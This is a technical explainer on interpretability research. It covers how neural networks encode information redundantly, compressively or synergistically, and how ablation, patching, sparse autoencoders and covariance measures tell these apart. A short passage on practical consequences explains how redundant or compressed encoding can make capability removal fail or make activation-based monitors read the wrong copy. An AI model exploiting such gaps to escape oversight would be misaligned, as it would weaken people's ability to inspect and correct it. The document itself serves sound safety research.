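# Distinguishing redundant encoding from compressed encoding when interpreting neural networks

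## What redundant, compressed and synergistic encoding mean

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units, and training sets the numerical weights that connect them. Nobody decides in advance what each unit will represent. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of trained networks, have to work out afterwards where a network keeps a given piece of information and how the rest of the network uses it. This is harder because a network can hold the same information in several places (redundant encoding) or represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions (compressed encoding). In either case, removing one unit often changes very little.

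Removing a neuron that is active whenever some concept is present may barely change a model's output. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights. Six neurons in six different layers push the model towards words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". The researchers switched off nearly all the other neurons in those layers, so that the six had to produce the behaviour alone, and then removed the six in every combination. They measured the damage by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model's predicted probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. The divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons in place and 4.56 with all six removed. Removing any one of them left it between 0.06 and 0.07,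 so someone testing the neurons one at a time would have wrongly ruled out all six. Removing all six from otherwise intact layers did similar damage.

However, removing a single neuron sometimes has a large effect. In another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

When removing a neuron has no effect, there are at least four possible explanations. The neuron's activity may track the concept even though nothing later in the network depends on it. A copy of the information may exist elsewhere. The network may have spread the concept over many neurons, so that each holds a small share. Or later components may have changed their output in response and made up part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair.

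### The parts of a network and the ways to intervene on them

When a network processes an input, each unit, or neuron, takes a numerical value called its activation. The activations of a layer with 50 units form a list of 50 numbers, which is also a point in a 50-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern across the units, such as "neuron 3 up, neuron 8 down by half as much". A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this sentence is true". Many researchers assume that features correspond to directions, which may or may not line up with single neurons. A component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on separately, such as a neuron, a layer or a direction.

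Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as a sum:

stream after layer n = input vector + (attention output + MLP output), added up over layers 1 to n.

The attention output comes from several attention heads, which move information between token positions. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time and applies a nonlinear function separately to each of its units, called MLP neurons. Because the stream is a sum, components in different layers can write the same thing into it, and a later layer can use the total without separating the contributions. A normalisation step rescales the stream to a standard size before a component reads it, so removing one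 contribution also changes the scale of the others.

At the end, the network converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Another function then turns the logits into probabilities. Researchers often track the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one.

Ablation replaces a component's activation to see what the network loses. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, and resample ablation sets it to its value on another input. These methods can give very different results for the same neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) ablated twelve neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, as it answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting the neurons to zero cut the logit difference by 27%. Giving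 them their values from other capital questions left it unchanged, because those values hardly varied between questions. The answer depended on a nearly constant signal, and nothing suggested that the neurons held information about any particular city. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that for other neurons, in the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, values from a contrasting input did more damage than zeros or averages. Those neurons carried information about the specific input, and the replacement values drove the model towards the wrong answer.

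Activation patching copies a component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another. The two inputs differ in the property under study, so the researcher can predict how the output should change. Yavuz used riddles with a hidden intermediate step, one of which leads through Simba, the hero of *The Lion King*, to the answer Scar. Qwen3-1.7B replied "Simba" to this riddle when twelve neurons' activations were copied in from a run on a question that asked directly for the film's main character. With this kind of patching, the model began its reply with the intermediate name in 9 of 11 such riddles. It never did so when twelve random neurons were patched instead.

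Steering adds a vector to the activations, usually along a feature's supposed direction, to change the network's behaviour. If it works, later layers respond to that direction, but the network may also represent the same thing in other ways. Barez and colleagues give this caution about a well-known direction that makes language models refuse requests.

### Three kinds of encoding

Interventions measure effects on the output, whereas information theory measures how much an observer can learn about one quantity from another, whether or not the network uses that information. The entropy of a target Y, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), is the uncertainty about Y in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. The mutual information I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) is the drop in that uncertainty once the observer knows X. If half the sentences in a test are true,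 a neuron whose activation shows with certainty whether each sentence is true carries one bit about truth, and an unrelated neuron carries none.

An encoding is **redundant** when an observer can read the same information about a stated target from each of several components. It is **synergistic** when some information about the target is available only from several components together, as when the target is whether two neurons agree. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) describes the framework that defines these terms formally by splitting the total information into redundant, unique and synergistic parts.

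A feature spread thinly across many units is easy to mistake for a redundant one. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model with logic-like units. Ablating a unit that distinguished function words from content words changed predictions by less than 0.001 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Removing the matching direction from the layer's whole output harmed predictions 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal size. The paper calls this redundancy. The model plainly uses the feature, but the result would look much the same whether every unit held a full copy of it or only a small part.

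An encoding is **compressed** when the network represents more features than it has dimensions. The best-studied form is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. One of them had to pass five features through two dimensions. It kept only the two most important features when all five were often active, but kept more than two when they were sparse, meaning rarely active, by placing them along overlapping directions. Overlap causes interference because an active feature also produces a weak signal for the features it overlaps with. However, sparse features are seldom active at the same time, and a nonlinear function can filter out much of the weak signal.

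*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition that requires the feature directions to overlap and a single decoder to recover every feature to within a stated tolerance. Without the decoder requirement, any set of overlapping directions would qualify. Both requirements can hold for a few features in a wide layer, so a claim of compression must also show that there are more recoverable features than dimensions.

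Compression does not always lose information. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) points to a mathematical guarantee that features can be perfectly recovered from fewer dimensions if they are sparse enough and the mapping meets certain conditions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), however, defines superposition as lossy compression, in which a layer encodes more than it can hold without features interfering with each other.

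### Why redundancy and compression are not opposites

A claim of redundancy is incomplete without specifying the components, the target and the readout. If five neurons in one layer each carry a feature in full, the feature is redundant across neurons, but it may be present in only one layer and so not redundant across layers. Redundancy can also depend on the target. Two neurons may carry the same information about whether a noun is plural but different information about everything else.

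The choice of readout matters because one decoder may recover information that another cannot. Shi and colleagues analyze two features that share one dimension in opposite directions. As the features become rare, a decoder that clips negative values recovers both almost perfectly, while no linear decoder explains more than half the variance of either. A successful readout also doesn't show that the network itself uses the information. Their survey includes a result by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that a linear map can recover whether any given pair of inputs is active together from certain random one-layer networks, although nobody trained those networks to compute it.

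Compression describes how a given set of features fits into a given number of dimensions, whereas redundancy describes where the information about one target is located. A layer can have either property without the other. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives a hypothetical example of 100 neurons, each of which represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. These neurons compress 200 features into 100 dimensions without redundancy, because each feature is on only one neuron. A layer is redundant but not compressed if two of its neurons represent the same feature and it still has more neurons than it needs.

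A small trained network can spread each feature across several neurons while also using each neuron for several features. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained 50 neurons to apply a simple function to each of 100 sparse features. With the usual squared-error penalty, the network learned half the features and ignored the rest. With a penalty on the fourth power of the error, which punishes large mistakes more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. Each feature then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features.

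Suppose one feature is active alone in this network. If the observer already knows which feature it is, any of its five to seven neurons gives its size, so the code is redundant about size. If the observer doesn't know, one firing neuron still leaves ten or more candidates, and only the pattern across neurons identifies the feature. To test the pattern's importance, the researchers moved one feature's activation values onto another feature's neurons. The network's top output was the second feature in every pair they tried. The code in these 50 neurons is therefore compressed across features and redundant about a feature's size, but the neurons must be read in combination to identify the feature.

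### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons must respond to more than one feature. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, for several reasons, although people often treat the two as the same.

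The simplest case is a rotation. If two features each have their own neuron and both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron then responds to both features. Shi and colleagues note that the directions are still at right angles and that rotating them back restores the original code exactly. Nothing ties features to individual coordinates in the residual stream, so *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* treats mixed responses there as expected even without superposition.

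Training can also produce polysemantic neurons by accident. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which such neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Some computations also call for mixed responses. For example, a network can multiply x by y by computing (x+y)² − (x−y)² and dividing by four, and the neurons that compute those squares respond to both x and y, even though the problem has only two quantities. A neuron may also track one coherent property for which people have no word, in which case its top examples will look unrelated to an observer.

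Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each of these contributes in a real language model. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Neurons are also not generally unreadable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that researchers train to separate overlapping features.

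### What the distinction changes in practice

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning and editing their internal mechanisms among the field's goals. Both depend on first locating the relevant information, which has more than one correct location when it is encoded redundantly. Among the riddles whose answer the twelve-neuron patch flipped, Yavuz often found two non-overlapping subsets of the twelve that each reversed the logit difference on their own. This happened in 3 of 10 riddles for Qwen3-1.7B and in 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Naming only one of the two subsets as the location would be correct but seriously incomplete.

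An attempt to remove a capability can fail if the network encodes it redundantly, because the capability can survive in any copy left intact. If the encoding is compressed, the edit can damage other features. For example, deleting one neuron from the 50-neuron network above would disturb at least ten features.

Redundancy is less of a problem for monitoring, because a classifier trained on the activations needs only one readable copy. But that copy may not be the one that drives the behaviour, and if the two differ, the classifier will read the wrong one. Under compression, interference from other features can also cause false alarms.

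Negative results need the most care. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking any one, two or three neurons in a set of four did mild damage, but masking all four raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by up to five or six orders of magnitude. A safety argument that the model does not need a neuron because removing it did little damage would have seemed sound for each of the four.

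## What each kind of encoding does under ablation: five small examples

The five codes below are simple enough to work out by hand, unlike those of a trained language model. For each code, we state what every neuron encodes and how a readout turns the activations into an output, so the only unknown is the effect of an ablation.

Let D(A) be the damage from ablating component A, meaning the fall in some measure of the output. The interaction between A and B is then

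interaction = D(A and B together) − D(A) − D(B).

The interaction between two components is positive when removing both does more damage than the separate removals add up to, negative when it does less, and zero when the two are equal. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this sign convention, and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses it for components patched at the same time.

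*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) calculates the same difference in a model with 1.5 billion weights, but defines its interaction term with the opposite sign. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), which studies a network trained on biological data from single cells, cites an experiment on 20 pairs of related features. Ablating both features in a pair always had less effect than the sum of the separate effects, and the paper interprets this shortfall as redundancy. By the definition above, the shortfall is a negative interaction, which can come from two copies of a signal or from a code with no redundancy.

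### Two copies of a sign

Suppose s is +1 or −1 with equal probability, two neurons both take the value s, and the readout adds them. The margin, which is the sum multiplied by the correct sign, is 2. Zeroing either neuron alone removes half the margin, leaving 1, and zeroing both removes all of it, so the interaction is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

Now let the readout return only the sign of the sum, tossing a coin if the sum is zero, and measure accuracy instead. Zeroing one neuron changes the sum from 2s to s, which has the same sign, so accuracy stays at 1. Zeroing both makes the sum zero, so the readout tosses a coin and accuracy falls to 0.5. Both single damages are 0, the joint damage is 0.5, and the interaction is +0.5. Each neuron is a backup for the other. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that ablating single components systematically misses redundant causes, as it does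 for both neurons here.

The thresholded readout is the additive one with an extra step, so a researcher could get either result from the same network by choosing to track the margin or the accuracy. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a related result for a single component and the paths that bypass it. The interaction between them is zero if everything downstream is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant) over the range that the patch covers. Adding two neurons is affine, but taking a sign is not. They found essentially no interaction of this kind in 99 of 129 small transformers that other researchers had compiled from written programs, and they warn that benchmarks built from such models probably don't reflect real transformers.

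Real transformers also show large positive interactions. Gong and colleagues studied GPT-2 small on sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. Three attention heads help the model answer "Mary". Ablating all three changed the margin between the two names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight other heads compensated. Ablating those eight as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. This only partly resembles the thresholded copies, because the eight heads change their output when the first three are ablated, while the two neurons here never do.

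Testing pairs isn't enough either when there are more than two copies. If three neurons hold s and the readout takes the sign of their sum, removing any one or two does no damage, and removing all three does 0.5 damage. Every pairwise interaction is zero, and the whole effect comes from removing the three neurons together. This is why both Gong and colleagues and Vaidvanathan and colleagues split joint damage into single effects, pairwise interactions and further terms for every larger group.

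### Why the same information can give different damage

In both versions of the two-neuron code, each neuron alone carries one full bit about s, and the pair still carries only one bit, so the information is fully redundant. But removing a neuron halves the margin under one readout and leaves it unchanged under the other.

*Shannon observables* (Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) explains the gap exactly for one common measure of damage, log loss (the average number of bits by which a model's probabilities fall short of certainty about the right answer). The rise in log loss after an ablation has two parts. The first is the lost information about the target that no readout could recover from the surviving components. The second is the extra mismatch between the fixed readout and the best readout that could be fitted to those components.

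The additive code shows how large the mismatch can be. Suppose the network turns its margin m into a probability 1/(1 + e^(−m)) for the correct sign. The log loss is 0.18 bits with both neurons in place, 0.45 bits with one and 1 bit with neither. Removing one neuron therefore costs 0.27 bits, although the surviving copy still determines s completely. The lost information is zero and all of the damage is mismatch, because the readout's weights suit a sum of 2 and a sum of 1 gives it less confidence than the evidence warrants. (The joint damage is 0.82 bits, so the interaction on this measure is about +0.28, whereas it was zero on the margin.)

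Doubling the weight on the surviving neuron would repair the damage. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) calls two such neurons redundant because either can replace the other once someone adjusts the outgoing weights. But an ablation experiment leaves the weights as they are. Information is redundant if a suitable readout could do without one of the copies, but the copies provide causal backup only if the network's actual readout can do without one.

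A copy may provide no backup. If the readout uses only neuron 1, neuron 2 can hold a perfect copy of s, yet removing it has no effect, even when neuron 1 is also missing. Alternatively, neuron 1 might pass s to neuron 2, with the readout taking only neuron 2's sign. Both neurons still hold s, but zeroing either one stops s from reaching the readout and lowers performance by 0.5. Zeroing both lowers it by the same 0.5, so the interaction is −0.5. Two copies of one bit can therefore produce an interaction of zero, +0.5 or −0.5, depending on the wiring.

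### Exclusive-or of two bits

Two neurons hold independent random bits, and the target is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they agree. The readout computes the target correctly. One bit alone gives no information about the target, because the other bit is equally likely to match it or not. The two bits together determine the target, so this code is purely synergistic.

Resample ablation of either neuron alone reduces accuracy to 0.5, and so does resampling both. The damage is therefore 0.5 for each neuron alone and 0.5 for both together, so the interaction is −0.5.

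A classifier trained on one of the exclusive-or neurons would do no better than chance, even though ablating that neuron destroys the behaviour. With the thresholded copies, a classifier can recover all the information from one neuron, but ablating that neuron has no effect. Running both tests on single neurons would therefore separate these two codes. The interaction alone would not separate exclusive-or from two copies in a chain, because it is −0.5 for both. In each case, ablating either neuron reduces the output to chance, so ablating the other does no further damage.

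Ablating more components can even do less damage. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small with values from another prompt, the logit difference fell by 3.68. It fell further when they patched only the 26 heads in the known circuit for the task.

### Three features in two neurons

Superposition in its simplest two-dimensional form places three features at 120 degrees to one another. Elhage and colleagues observed this triangle in their trained networks. The features' directions across the two neurons are

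A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

To read a feature, the readout multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the results. If only B is active, with strength 1, its reading is 1 and the readings of A and C are −0.5. A rectifier (ReLU) then sets the two negative readings to zero. Shi and colleagues point out that recovery is therefore exact whenever only one feature is active. It fails completely when all three are equally active, because the directions cancel and both neurons read zero, as they do when no feature is active.

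Zeroing the first neuron removes the first number from every direction. The features' own readings go from 1, 1, 1 to 0, 0.75, 0.75, so A disappears. The overlap between B and C also changes, from −0.5 to −0.75, so they cancel each other when both are active. Each then reads 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, compared with 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in the intact code.

Zeroing the second neuron does a different kind of harm, because the output no longer shows whether B or C was present. A's reading stays at 1, while the readings for B and C fall to 0.25 and their overlap becomes +0.25. The rectifier doesn't remove positive interference, so when B is active alone, B and C both give a reading of 0.25.

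Removing both neurons takes every feature's own reading to zero, a damage of 1. The damage from removing each neuron alone adds up to the same amount, 1 + 0 = 1 for A and 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 for B and C, so every interaction is zero. Interactions alone therefore can't distinguish this code from the summed copies. The evidence of compression here is that removing one neuron damages several features at once.

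The pattern also depends on the triangle's orientation relative to the neurons. Rotating it by 45 degrees doesn't change any overlap, but zeroing the first neuron then leaves own readings of 0.50, 0.07 and 0.93 for A, B and C. Someone who tested only C would find a 7% loss and might dismiss a neuron that carries nearly all of B.

### One feature spread over 1,000 neurons

The last code resembles a real layer more closely. A feature has a random pattern of plus and minus signs across 1,000 neurons, with equal weight on each, and many other features have their own random patterns across the same neurons. When the feature is active with strength 1, each neuron contributes 0.001 to the feature's reading. Zeroing one neuron therefore lowers the reading by 0.1%, and zeroing half of them lowers it by half.

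Another active feature contributes to the reading, but its signs agree with this feature's signs on only about half the neurons. Most of the contributions therefore cancel, and what remains has a typical size of √1000 × 0.001, or about 0.032. The signal is about 32 times as large as this interference. Removing 500 random neurons reduces the signal to 0.5 and the interference to √500 × 0.001, or about 0.022, so the ratio is still about 22. In general the ratio is the square root of the number of neurons left, so even 100 neurons would give a ratio of 10.

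*SynthSAEBench* (2026) finds the same square-root law for the strongest overlap among random directions, and *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) predicts it for typical overlaps in networks that represent far more features than they have dimensions. The arithmetic assumes that interference behaves like noise. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), this assumption holds for sparse, weakly correlated features, but strongly correlated features can reinforce one another's readings.

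The ratio also depends on how many features are active at once. If k others are active, their interference grows by a factor of √k, so with 100 of them the ratio is 3.2 in the intact layer and 2.2 after half the neurons are removed. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that a simple linear readout very probably works on a given input if the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of active features times the logarithm of the total number of features. A layer near that limit would have few dimensions to spare.

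This feature survives the loss of any one neuron, but when many other features are active, a single neuron gives almost no information about it. Whether the feature counts as redundant depends on which of these two properties the word refers to. Gutknecht and colleagues separate them with an example in which any two of three sources reveal the target, but no single source reveals anything about it. The information survives the loss of any one source even though no source holds a copy of it.

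Removing random parts of a layer does not easily distinguish replicated features from the spread-out code. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) found that many random subsets of an image model's neurons do about as well as the whole layer, and described the features as replicated. The spread-out code would give a similar result without replicating anything.

*Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact* (Takeshita et al., 2025) tested six text encoders, which turn a passage into a list of numbers, on 26 search and classification tasks. Removing a random half of the dimensions reduced performance by less than 10%. Serious losses begin when around 70% are removed, according to earlier work cited in *To MRL or not to MRL* (Takeshita et al., 2026). Further training that made the dimensions less correlated did not make the encoders more fragile.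 It should have done so if the dimensions were near-copies, so the result counts against literal copies and fits a spread-out code. However, the 2025 paper proposes another explanation, that many dimensions slightly harm performance, so a random cut removes harmful ones along with useful ones.

The table compares the five codes. It gives damage as a fraction of the intact value for the margin and the readings, and as lost accuracy for the other two.

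| Code | Measure | Single damage | Joint damage | Interaction | Effect on other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies, summed | Margin | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 | None present |
| Two copies, sign of the sum | Accuracy | 0 and 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | None present |
| Exclusive-or | Accuracy | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | None present |
| Three features in two neurons | Own readings of A, B, C | Neuron 1: 1, 0.25, 0.25. Neuron 2: 0, 0.75, 0.75 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | Overlap of B and C goes from −0.5 to −0.75 (neuron 1) or +0.25 (neuron 2) |
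| One feature over 1,000 neurons | Own reading | 0.001 each | 0.5 for half the neurons | 0 | Every other feature also loses half |

### Telling copies from a spread-out feature

Ablating one neuron at a time usually won't distinguish the thresholded copies from the spread-out feature. The damage is zero for the copies and 0.1% for the spread-out feature, a difference most experiments are too noisy to detect. Joint ablation may not distinguish them either. If the spread-out feature carries the sign s and the network outputs only the sign of its reading, removing any one neuron doesn't reduce accuracy, but removing all 1,000 reduces it by 0.5. The interaction is therefore +0.5, the same as for two copies.

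Ablating a neuron that the network never uses also leaves the output unchanged. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on a component's activation, its local effect on the output and the damage from ablating it alone can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. We can see why by adding a third neuron that also holds s but has no connection to the readout. All three neurons then have the same activation, and the output stays the same if any one of them is changed slightly or zeroed. Once neuron 1 has been removed, zeroing neuron 2 changes the output but zeroing neuron 3 still doesn't.

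Removing the feature's direction is a better test of whether the network uses the feature at all. The direction is the average activation over inputs with s = +1 minus the average over inputs with s = −1. For the two connected copies, it weights both neurons equally, and for the spread-out feature, it is the whole pattern of signs. Subtracting the activations' component along this direction brings accuracy to 0.5 for the copies and the reading to zero for the spread-out feature. The function-word feature described earlier, in the language model with logic-like units, behaved this way.

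The two codes then differ in how much ablation damages other features. Zeroing the two copies removes s and leaves everything else in the layer intact, if those neurons encode nothing else. Zeroing neurons cannot remove the spread-out feature so cleanly, because every other feature loses the same share of its reading. Removing the feature's direction typically reduces another random feature's reading by only 0.1% (their overlap of 0.032, squared). A large gap between the side effects of zeroing neurons and removing the direction is therefore evidence that the feature shares its neurons with others.

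Copies can also sit on neurons that serve other features, so this isn't evidence against them. To check for copies, the experimenter can remove all but one neuron. One copy is enough for full accuracy, but one neuron of the spread-out code leaves a signal of 0.001, the same size as the interference from a single other active feature.

The direction test can also fail. If the researcher had estimated the direction from neuron 1 alone, removing that direction would have left neuron 2 intact and accuracy at 1.

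## Testing whether a representation is compressed

A compressed representation has more features than dimensions, so the direct test is to count the features. The researcher obtains candidate features, counts how many the layer effectively uses, and compares that count with the number of dimensions. If the count is higher, the feature directions must overlap, so the researcher measures the interference between them. Finally, the researcher checks whether ablating feature directions affects the network more selectively than ablating neurons.

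### Sparse autoencoders as a source of candidate features

Sometimes the features are known in advance. A language model's output layer needs a direction for every token in its vocabulary, and *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* points out that models fit more than fifty thousand tokens into at most a few thousand dimensions. Researchers have no such list of features for the layers inside the network, so they usually estimate one with a sparse autoencoder.

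This is a small separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns the N activations, x, into D numbers called latents, z₁ to z_D, where D is usually several times N. Its decoder multiplies each dictionary direction by its latent and adds up the results to give a reconstruction, x′. Training minimises

‖x − x′‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_D|).

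The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises activity in the latents, so that most are zero on any given input. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest latents.

If the layer is in superposition and training goes well, each latent corresponds to one feature. But the researcher chooses the number of latents, D, so having more latents than neurons is not evidence of compression. The evidence has to come from how much the autoencoder uses each latent.

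### From latents to an effective number of features

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* measures this use with entropy. Each latent's share, pᵢ, is its total activation over a large sample of inputs divided by the total activation of all the latents. The effective number of features, F, and the degree of superposition, ψ, are then

F = e^(H(p)), where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and ψ = F / N.

Four latents with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one latent accounts for 97% and the other three for 1% each, F is about 1.2. When ψ is above 1, the layer has more effective features than neurons.

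The measure ψ distinguishes copies from compression in simple cases. If two neurons copy the same on-or-off feature, one latent can reconstruct both, so ψ is 0.5. For three equally active features spaced 120 degrees apart in two neurons, ψ should be 1.5.

To validate the method, the researchers trained 100 toy networks to pass 20 features through five neurons, with sparsity ranging from almost none to almost total. They read the feature directions from the networks' weights to get reference values that did not depend on an autoencoder. The autoencoder's values correlated with the reference values at r = 0.94. A simpler measure based on weight size gave values of 0.1 to 0.7 on the autoencoders, while the correct values ranged from 1 to 4.

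Small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences are a useful negative case, probably because their features are active on too many inputs for superposition to work. As the researchers reduced the number of dimensions in these networks, ψ rose to 1 and stopped there, and further reductions destroyed performance.

A high correlation shows that the method ranks networks well, but it would be just as high if every count were double the true value. The paper recommends comparing networks under identical settings rather than taking a single count literally. For one MLP layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, it gives 5,600 effective features in the text and 10,000 in a figure, or about 11 and 20 per dimension. Either number would indicate heavy compression, but the gap is a reason not to quote either as a measured fact.

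A ψ below 1 doesn't rule out compression, because F gives little weight to rare features. The paper gives the example of a network with 1,000 interpretable features but only 50 effective ones. In a layer of 100 neurons, ψ would be 0.5 even though the layer held ten features per neuron. Rare features are the easiest to store in superposition, so the number of active latents is worth reporting alongside F.

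The researchers used the measure to test a proposal by Elhage and colleagues that interference makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. If so, training on such inputs should reduce superposition, but it did so only in some networks. F fell by up to 60% on ten-class image problems but as much as doubled on two-class problems. Wide networks tended to gain effective features, while narrow ones tended to lose them. In ResNet-18, an image network, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late ones.

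### Measuring interference and ablating directions

For feature directions of length one, the interference between two features is the inner product of their directions. It is 0 at right angles and ±1 when the directions coincide or are opposite. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound. With n features in N dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

√((n − N) / (N(n − 1))).

For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, this comes to 0.095, so a heavily compressed layer need not contain any large overlaps. The survey also describes a measure of how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. For directions wᵢ of length one, it is

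Cᵢ = 1 / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes the feature's overlap with itself. A feature that overlaps with nothing has a Cᵢ of 1, and two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension have 0.5 each. These values can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

Overlap alone doesn't show compression. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained toy networks with 20 features and 20 dimensions, so every feature could have its own dimension. When each feature was absent from 99% of inputs, about 82% of features still looked superposed after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000. The early overlap appeared because rare features occur in few training examples and the network had not finished learning them. A control network with as many dimensions as features would expose the error of mistaking incomplete training for compression.

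The last step is to compare neurons with directions. Arora and colleagues made this comparison in Llama-3.1-8B, using sentences where the verb has to match a singular or plural subject, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked MLP neurons by their estimated effect on the verb. Keeping about 200 of them and setting the rest to their averages preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right form, and setting only those neurons to their averages removed nearly all of it. Circuits of autoencoder directions were no smaller.

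The researchers needed about 100 times as many units when they used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which mix many neurons together, instead of individual neurons. Comparing autoencoder directions only with those coordinates would have overstated the case for superposition. Still, needing only 200 neurons doesn't show that the layers are uncompressed, because the same neurons may serve many other features. Testing that would require measuring what else ablating them damages.

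Ablating a direction can also fail because of a problem with the autoencoder. Researchers often count a feature as recovered if some dictionary direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the true one. In one of Bal's toy experiments, 22 features met this criterion. Ablating the matching latent had no effect for 2 of the 22 in a well-trained autoencoder and for 17 in a badly trained one, because the latent was never active when the feature was present. Removing the direction from the activations themselves avoids this problem, since it works whether or not the latent is active.

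### Two tests of redundancy across neurons

An effective feature count gives little information about how a layer spreads each feature over its neurons. One test for redundancy uses the covariance matrix of the activations, which shows how each pair of neurons varies together. Its eigenvalues are the variances of the activations along a set of perpendicular directions, ordered from largest to smallest. For two neurons that are exact copies, the first eigenvalue equals their total variance and the second is zero.

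In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) treat fast decay of the eigenvalues as a sign of redundancy. They fit a power law in which the nth eigenvalue is proportional to n^α, so a more negative α means faster decay. In an image autoencoder, α was just below −1 in the first layers, above −1 in the middle and below −1 again at the end. In the language model GPT-2 XL, it stayed above −1 at every depth, which suggests less redundancy.

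They also projected the image network's activations onto random directions while showing it a smoothly moving dot. In a redundant code, a few smooth patterns account for most of the variance, so a random mixture of neurons should change smoothly. Their theory puts the boundary at α = −1. The projections were jagged in early layers and smoother in later ones.

Bi, Zhu and Calhoun (2025), in *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization*, turn the eigenvalues into a single score. They divide each eigenvalue by the total, take e to the power of the entropy of these shares to get an effective rank r, and define redundancy as 1 − r/N, so two exact copies score 0.5.

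None of these measures can detect compression. As *Superposition as Lossy Compression* points out, a covariance matrix for N neurons has a rank of at most N, however many features the layer holds. If features are independent and equally active, the three at 120 degrees produce two equal eigenvalues, and so do two features with one neuron each.

The other test measures how well a random subset of a layer's neurons performs compared with the whole layer. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* trained a linear classifier on the subset and found the smallest number of neurons, f, that kept a chosen fraction of the full layer's performance on average. The redundancy score is 1 − f/N, where N is the number of neurons in the layer. In ResNet50, a larger image network whose last hidden layer has 2,048 neurons, a random 20% of that layer came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy at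 sorting images into ten everyday categories.

The score depends heavily on the target. With a threshold of 90% of full performance, it was 0.9 for the ten categories but only 0.2 for telling apart 102 kinds of flower. The score also depends on the layer's width. In a version of the network with only eight neurons in that layer, it took more than 90% of them to come close to full performance.

Both duplicated and spread-out codes can allow a feature to be read from a random subset of neurons. Suppose 1,000 neurons hold 50 features, with 20 exact copies of each. A random 200 neurons will include at least one copy of a given feature about 99% of the time. In a spread-out code, the feature's signal in the same subset is still about 14 times as strong as the interference from one other active feature.

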